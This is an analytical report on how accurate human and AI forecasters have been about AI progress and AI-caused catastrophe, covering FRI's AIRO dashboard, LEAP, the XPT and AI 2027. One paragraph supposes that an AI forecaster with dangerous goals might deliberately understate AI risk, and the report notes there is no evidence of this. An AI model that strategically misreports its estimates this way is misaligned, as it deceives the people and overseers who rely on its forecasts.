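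The calculation assumes that the date of general AI is unrelated to its effect on jobs, and different people answered each question. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the people forecasting employment either expect general AI later or expect it to replace far fewer workers.

### Government action

In June 2026, 59 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. LEAP's superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict a model's initial release by 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, because a government could require companies to protect their models from theft without blocking a release. Metaculus also has a question on whether governments will nationalise any of several AI companies before 2030, but only three people had answered it by June.

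## Risk estimates produced by AI forecasters

In September 2026, the median forecast of four AI models was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. LEAP's experts had given 0.3% and 2% a few months earlier. FRI publishes the models' forecasts on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). FRI argues that these forecasts deserve attention because AI systems now predict ordinary events about as accurately as the best human forecasters.

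### How an AI forecaster works

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model with a single prompt. Metaculus ranked 65 such bots in early 2026. Each received the question, its resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. Before answering, the model had to write down how much time was left until the question resolved, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that would lead to "no" and one that would lead to "yes". The prompt also included a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

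More elaborate systems do their own research. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one that the hedge fund Bridgewater built:

1. Several AI agents research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides what to look for next.
2. Each agent gives a probability and its reasons.
3. A supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, for example to check a fact or find a base rate. It then gives a combined forecast.
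4. A statistical correction moves the forecast away from 50%.

Combining several runs matters because in any single run the agent can miss an important article or rely on the wrong base rate. When the researchers simply asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The last step uses Platt scaling, a method closely related to extremising, to correct a tendency to hedge, such as answering 60% when the true probability is 85%.

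In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% probability, citing 212 sources, after a five-minute run that cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know before 2040 whether any of these estimates was right, though their agreement is reassuring.

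Some habits that help bots in tournaments would harm their forecasts of rare disasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that among the winning bots in one tournament, those that kept their forecasts between a fixed minimum and maximum tended to score higher. These limits protect a bot from a very bad score when it misreads a question, but a bot that never went below 1% could not assign a catastrophe a probability of 0.01%.

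### Are AI systems as accurate as superforecasters?

FRI's test, ForecastBench, draws half of its questions from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

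By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had mostly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paper *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before. FRI considers market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events, while forecasters can do well on data questions by looking up numbers and calculating base rates.

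Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were competing against human forecasts made at a single point in time. Those forecasts all came from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment also complained that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were not the kind that decision-makers ask.

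The main problem, which FRI had already acknowledged, is that comparing new AI forecasts with old human ones requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. FRI also said the results were more consistent with AI matching human forecasters than beating them, and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The extrapolation is necessary because the humans and the newer AI systems answered different questions. On market questions, ForecastBench handles this by comparing each forecaster's error with the market's error on the same question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 resolved questions, which beat the market's 0.1003 by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on the questions it answered. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, so this lead is very weak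 evidence that Cassi's system is better than the superforecasters.

Metaculus provides a fairer comparison by giving its professional forecasters and the bots the same new questions each season, and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of the best bots against the professionals. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans won:

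| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours building his bot and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because anyone can enter and it has only about fifty questions, so luck can easily decide the top places. In his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster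 who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. They are also much cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

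### How AIRO produces its estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses this speed to repeat its forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the main sources it used.

FRI selects the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. It takes only one model from each family. At the launch on 11 September 2026, the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, so the one-per-family rule did not ensure a variety of developers.

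FRI publishes each model's forecast and the unweighted median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these medians from 10 September:

| | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

As in LEAP, a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity. It counts as AI-caused only if AI is the "proximate cause", and people can disagree about whether it is, just as they can in LEAP.

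The median forecasts imply that the annual risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. Subtracting each median from the next and dividing by the number of years gives a risk of about 0.14 percentage points a year from late 2027 to 2030, 0.28 points a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.13 points a year after that. These rates are rough because the differences between medians may not match any one model's forecast. But they show why a 0.01% forecast for the next year is compatible with a 6% forecast by 2050.

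AIRO also covers smaller disasters, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions. It forecasts their total harm over a period, and a threshold can be met through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which treats one death as equivalent to $2.2 million. The world could therefore cross this threshold with fewer than 100,000 deaths. AIRO has a separate question on AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity, which would include outcomes that leave most people alive but no longer in control.

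The median can change when a new model replaces an old one, even if nothing has happened in the world. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. If a new model that also forecast 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%. Following the individual models as well as the median therefore helps readers judge whether the risk has changed.

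### What if AI improves faster than expected?

FRI also asks each model to forecast the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead. On 10 September, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risks again, assuming a particular score. When the models assumed scores at their own 75th percentile, which left a one-in-four chance of a higher score, their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

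This effect is much smaller than in LEAP, whose experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was more than twelve times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both results can be right, because LEAP compared two very different worlds at the end of 2030, while AIRO's question is about somewhat faster progress over six months.

To be consistent, the models' forecasts should also fall when they assume slower progress, because the overall forecast is an average over all possible rates of progress. Suppose the 75th percentile is typical of the faster half of outcomes, so that half has 1.42 times the average risk. The slower half must then have about 0.58 times the average, since (1.42 + 0.58) / 2 = 1.

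There is some reason to worry about such mistakes. After talking to researchers at FRI, Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The researchers thought that the systems had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters. They also said that when a forecasting system is told to assume that powerful AI will arrive soon, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow. The factor of 1.42 could likewise come from a general association between better AI and greater danger.

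Even an accurate conditional forecast would not show that better AI causes the extra risk. A surprisingly high score might mean that companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, in which case holding down the score alone would remove only part of the danger. FRI is studying whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation by having them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do in the real world. This matters for AIRO because FRI has begun to publish preliminary forecasts of how different policies would affect the risk.

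### Are these forecasts independent evidence?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which includes many forecasts of AI risk, and AIRO's four models can look up more of them online. Their forecasts are therefore a less valuable check on those of experts and superforecasters than independent estimates would be.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question came from a survey of AI researchers and had no deadline. The models had no web access. Here are the results for the two groups:

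| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models agreed with each other far more than the researchers did. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements. They look more like an average of what people have written, modified by each company's training. Someone who saw only the models' answers would wrongly think that the researchers agreed about AI risk.

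AIRO's medians are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts (0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100) and far above those of the XPT's superforecasters. The match could be a coincidence, or sound independent reasoning may have led the models to similar estimates. But the models may also have learned from the experts' estimates, so it is hard to treat AIRO as confirming them.

ForecastBench shows how much AI forecasts can depend on human ones. Its market questions come with a recent market price, which superforecasters also saw. Dominus compared FRI's basic models with and without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. No market offers a reliable price for an AI catastrophe, so AIRO's models have none to start from. They should still do better than FRI's basic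 models did without a price, because those models could not search the news.

The best AI systems seem to add information that market prices lack. Alur and colleagues tested theirs on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone, which would not have happened if the system had only copied the price. Research by AI may therefore improve on human forecasts where there are recent facts to find and check. It is less clear what a model could find out about 2050 that the experts had missed.

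Using several models does little to correct mistakes that they share. If each of n forecasts has the same error variance, and the errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average, as a share of one forecast's variance, is

r + (1 − r) / n

Averaging four independent forecasts would reduce the variance to 25% of a single forecast's. If the correlation between forecasts were 0.8, averaging four would reduce it only to 85%, and averaging 241 only to 80%. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of catastrophe, but models that two companies trained on much the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

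The models may all err by hedging. If they move small probabilities towards 50%, as they do larger ones, AIRO's estimates are too high. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 to correct for this would cut the 2050 forecast from 6% to 1.6% and the 2030 forecast from 0.47% to 0.03%. Nobody knows whether extremising suits rare disasters, so these figures mainly show how sensitive the estimates are to this adjustment.

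FRI's choice of models may also raise the estimates. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate was 7.0% for the cheapest models and 13.2% for the most expensive. More capable models may estimate the danger more accurately, or they may differ in some other way, such as their training. Either way, an index that always uses the most capable models will probably show a higher risk than the average model would.

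The models are also estimating a danger that systems like them would pose. This could be an advantage, since language models can predict to some extent which questions they will answer correctly, and may have other information about their abilities that outsiders lack. But their developers decide how they respond to questions about AI risk, and have a commercial interest in the subject. A model with dangerous goals would also have a reason to give a low estimate, so its forecast would be least trustworthy when the danger was greatest. There is no evidence that any of AIRO's models has deliberately given a low estimate for this reason.

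Kauk suggests checking whether models give the same estimates when developers keep published forecasts out of the training data. For AIRO, researchers would also have to keep such forecasts out of the search results. If the models still gave about 6% by 2050, their agreement with human experts would be much stronger evidence than it is now. Until then, AIRO should only slightly change the estimate of someone who has already taken the experts' forecasts into account.

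## How accurate past forecasts about AI have been

Since 2022, superforecasters and most AI experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, in one case by a decade. They have been more accurate about its wider effects. Most expected little change in economic growth or employment by 2026, and so far there has been little. Forecasts of mass unemployment or catastrophe depend on judging both how quickly AI will improve and what wider effects it will have.

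### The first results from the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in the tournament. They were about AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology.

On four of the AI questions, progress was much faster than participants expected. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants had given these probabilities to the results that occurred:

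| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the median expert had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. It came in 2025, three years after the forecasts were made and ten years earlier than the median superforecaster expected.

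If we treat all four as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

The experts' forecasts were better than the superforecasters' on these four results, but it is hard to say by how much, because four is a small sample and the same advances in language models probably contributed to all of them. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). The experts' would imply about 1 in 500, which is roughly 65 times as likely. If instead any AI able to win Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores too, only the Olympiad forecasts would matter. The experts gave that result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio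 of less than 4 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group in the XPT from the least accurate, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI but better on some other topics, such as climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

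Superforecasters expected slower technological change than experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. Their mistakes about AI may therefore come from a general habit of expecting slow change, which often makes their forecasts more accurate.

Individual superforecasters and experts easily beat a group of educated members of the public, whose accuracy matched the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. But they did not beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both rules benefited from the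 choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

### The AI Digest survey

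People who already expected rapid progress made better forecasts of benchmark scores. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed the results.

AI Digest found most of the participants through its newsletter and posts on X. A few had strong forecasting records, but the group was not a panel of superforecasters. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

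While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that greatly improved the best scores on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
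| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks excellent, but it depended on the news about o3. Even AI enthusiasts who answered before the announcement underestimated a year's progress. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had reached by the end of 2024.

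The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen participants and suggests two causes. Some participants thought the tasks sounded difficult and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores because skill at hacking might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

Participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. Those who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

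The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time would give. The ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what its models could do, so they don't show that the models had harmed anyone.

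Participants expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling it would have produced only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

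But participants overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

### When AI matched the virologists

A wrong forecast about AI's abilities can also distort an estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

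The median expert put this at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tested AI models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

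The 0.3% estimate therefore rested partly on a mistake about AI. Let c be the chance that an expert gave to AI reaching the virologists' level in time, and r the annual risk if it did not. A consistent expert's overall estimate would be

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Since r cannot be negative, c can be at most about 20%. This limit is approximate because the figures are group medians. Someone who quotes 0.3% as the experts' current view is using a figure from people who thought AI was unlikely to reach this level so soon.

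The experts would not necessarily say 1.5% now. They may have imagined that AI had also become better at many other things, and answering questions about experiments is different from helping an amateur carry them out. Their conditional estimates also seem rough. The median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly lower than the estimate for success on the written test, even though enabling non-experts to make the virus seems more alarming.

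The experts thought that precautions could remove most of the extra risk. They estimated that the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Whether AI's success on the virology test has made an epidemic much more likely therefore depends partly on whether companies and governments take these steps.

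### LEAP's forecasts so far

Most of LEAP's questions have deadlines of 2027 or later. Some forecasts have nevertheless already proved too low, because the question asks for the highest score by a certain date, and a record cannot fall. Here are the main cases as of early December 2026:

| Question | Median forecast | What has happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 | Forecast too low |
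| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% soon after the survey | Forecast too low |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Open |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 (superforecasters) | Roughly equal in July 2026 | Open |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20.5% (superforecasters) | Two proofs in late 2026 | Open |

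The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a math benchmark. In mid-2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues also asked experts for a score that they thought had only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, and the median answer for 2030 was 93%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the end of 2030.

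The AI Digest group predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. LEAP's experts predicted 31% several months later. The difference might partly come from the information each group had about earlier scores. FRI told its panel that the best score so far was 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, whereas many AI Digest participants knew of the 24% that OpenAI had reported for o3.

Extending the trend would also have given too low a forecast here. The best score rose by about 22 points in the eight and a half months from April to December 2025, and the same increase over the next equally long period would have brought it to about 62%. Todd points out that benchmark scores shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line, because a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But assuming the same proportional growth in the odds, which allows for this,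 still gives only about 67%, so progress must have accelerated.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower, but FRI says it will resolve the question at 33% or higher. Todd reports a best score of 53% by the end of 2025.

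This jump is less impressive than the percentages suggest. A comment on FRI's post notes that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and each of the previous best models had solved one. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was still too low under the question's rules, but that error is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the FrontierMath result.

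METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they would take a human expert. In spring 2026, LEAP's panel forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, compared with the 1.5 hours that AI had reached when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Most of the expected progress was therefore recorded in under three weeks, though the model may have been ready earlier.

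That forecast was very probably too low as well. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If the length at an 80% success rate grew as fast, it would rise from 3.1 hours in May to about six hours by December. Todd's own forecast was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

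In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a human 24 hours. The best model at the time had an even chance on tasks of about five hours. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's benchmark has few very long tasks, so it may soon be impossible to tell whether forecasts like hers were right.

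LEAP's panel also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. FRI found rough parity between AI and superforecasters in July 2026, but this does not settle the question because AI has to beat their score.

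Superforecasters came closest of the three groups, although some of them said an early win for AI would mean little. One pointed out that if enough AI systems took the test, one of the systems would eventually pass the mark by chance. A simple trend line did better than any of the groups. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had extended the recent improvement in AI scores and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

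### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven open math problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by mid-2025, when LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at about 20% by the end of 2030. For 2040, the median expert said 60%, but a quarter of experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

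In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the answer, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until the solution breaks down. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. In November, an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

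Forecasters gave a one-in-five chance that the answer to LEAP's question would be yes by its deadline. In the ordinary sense of the question, the answer is already yes, more than four years early. But the question is still open because it depends on the Clay Institute reporting that someone has found a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains the Clay Institute's conditions. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

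A proof published in December 2026 could not qualify before December 2028. LEAP's 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and the 2030 version could go either way. The Clay Institute took seven years after publication to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. A similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve as "no" even though AI had solved two problems in 2026.

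The 20% forecast is therefore hard to interpret. Someone would also answer 20% if they thought AI had a 40% chance of solving a problem in time and the institute had a 50% chance of recognising the solution by 2030. We can't tell how many panellists had read the rules.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, had read them. He gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His forecasts for the later dates relied heavily on an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland expected rapid progress in mathematics and slow recognition, and so far he looks right about both.

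Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and now calls this "woefully off", which it was as a judgement about AI. But if he was answering LEAP's question, that question will probably resolve "no", giving him an excellent Brier score of about 0.005. Scoring forecasts by their exact wording would then reward his error, but it is necessary to stop people from reinterpreting their predictions later.

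Other forecasts about the same problems did not include a two-year wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. That was almost three decades too late. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. This will probably also be years too late, depending on how quickly journals review the proofs and whether the AI systems count as independent.

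### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd compares several groups' predictions with about 18 months of AI progress. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

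Hassabis's remark fits this pattern. A year and a half from the start of 2025 was mid-2026, and AI solved the first problem in September, though at a rival company. But such remarks are not probabilities, nobody has scored a complete list of them, and the successful ones are easy to remember. An event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted, which is more than a slight error. The boldest claim from company leaders is that AI will match or surpass humans between 2026 and 2029, and most of those deadlines have not passed.

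Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he includes his own mistakes. Of the five formal forecasts he checked, three were within the ranges he gave, and the other two were much too slow.

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates programming and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It described faster progress than almost any survey, which makes it a useful test of whether forecasts also overestimate progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what happened in 2025 and estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%.

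A pace of 65% means that events take 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as long as in the scenario. An event the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 32 months, in December 2027. At this pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would shift this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

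The single percentage hides large differences between the predictions:

| | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Their choice of method also affected the result. They first averaged within categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this less informative. The result for METR's task lengths was either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match their model. These choices deserve some scepticism because they were grading their own work, although they published every prediction and result.

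The scenario was too fast, but its errors were smaller than those of many forecasters who were more cautious. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He adds that its authors intended it as the single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecast. The fact that events have run somewhat behind it is therefore less of a failure than it would be for a median forecast.

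### Better AI and a changed world

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very quickly, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. By late 2026, he could not find the growth, job losses or radical changes in daily life that many had predicted.

One explanation is that effects on society take time. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in late 2024, and he forecast that this share would double every year, reaching 2.2% by 2027 and 17.3% by 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, but Mayland thought growth would be slower because the cars had to be built and each city had to approve them. The 2027 results will be a good test of whether superforecasters are better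 at predicting AI adoption than AI capabilities.

A second explanation is that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend or *AI 2027* suggests, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can grade, so they tend to leave out messy work with unclear goals.

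If Naam is right, forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may have been closer to the truth about AI's practical abilities. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge the related problem that nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete on METR's benchmark before a company could do without human programmers. They now also base their forecasts on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

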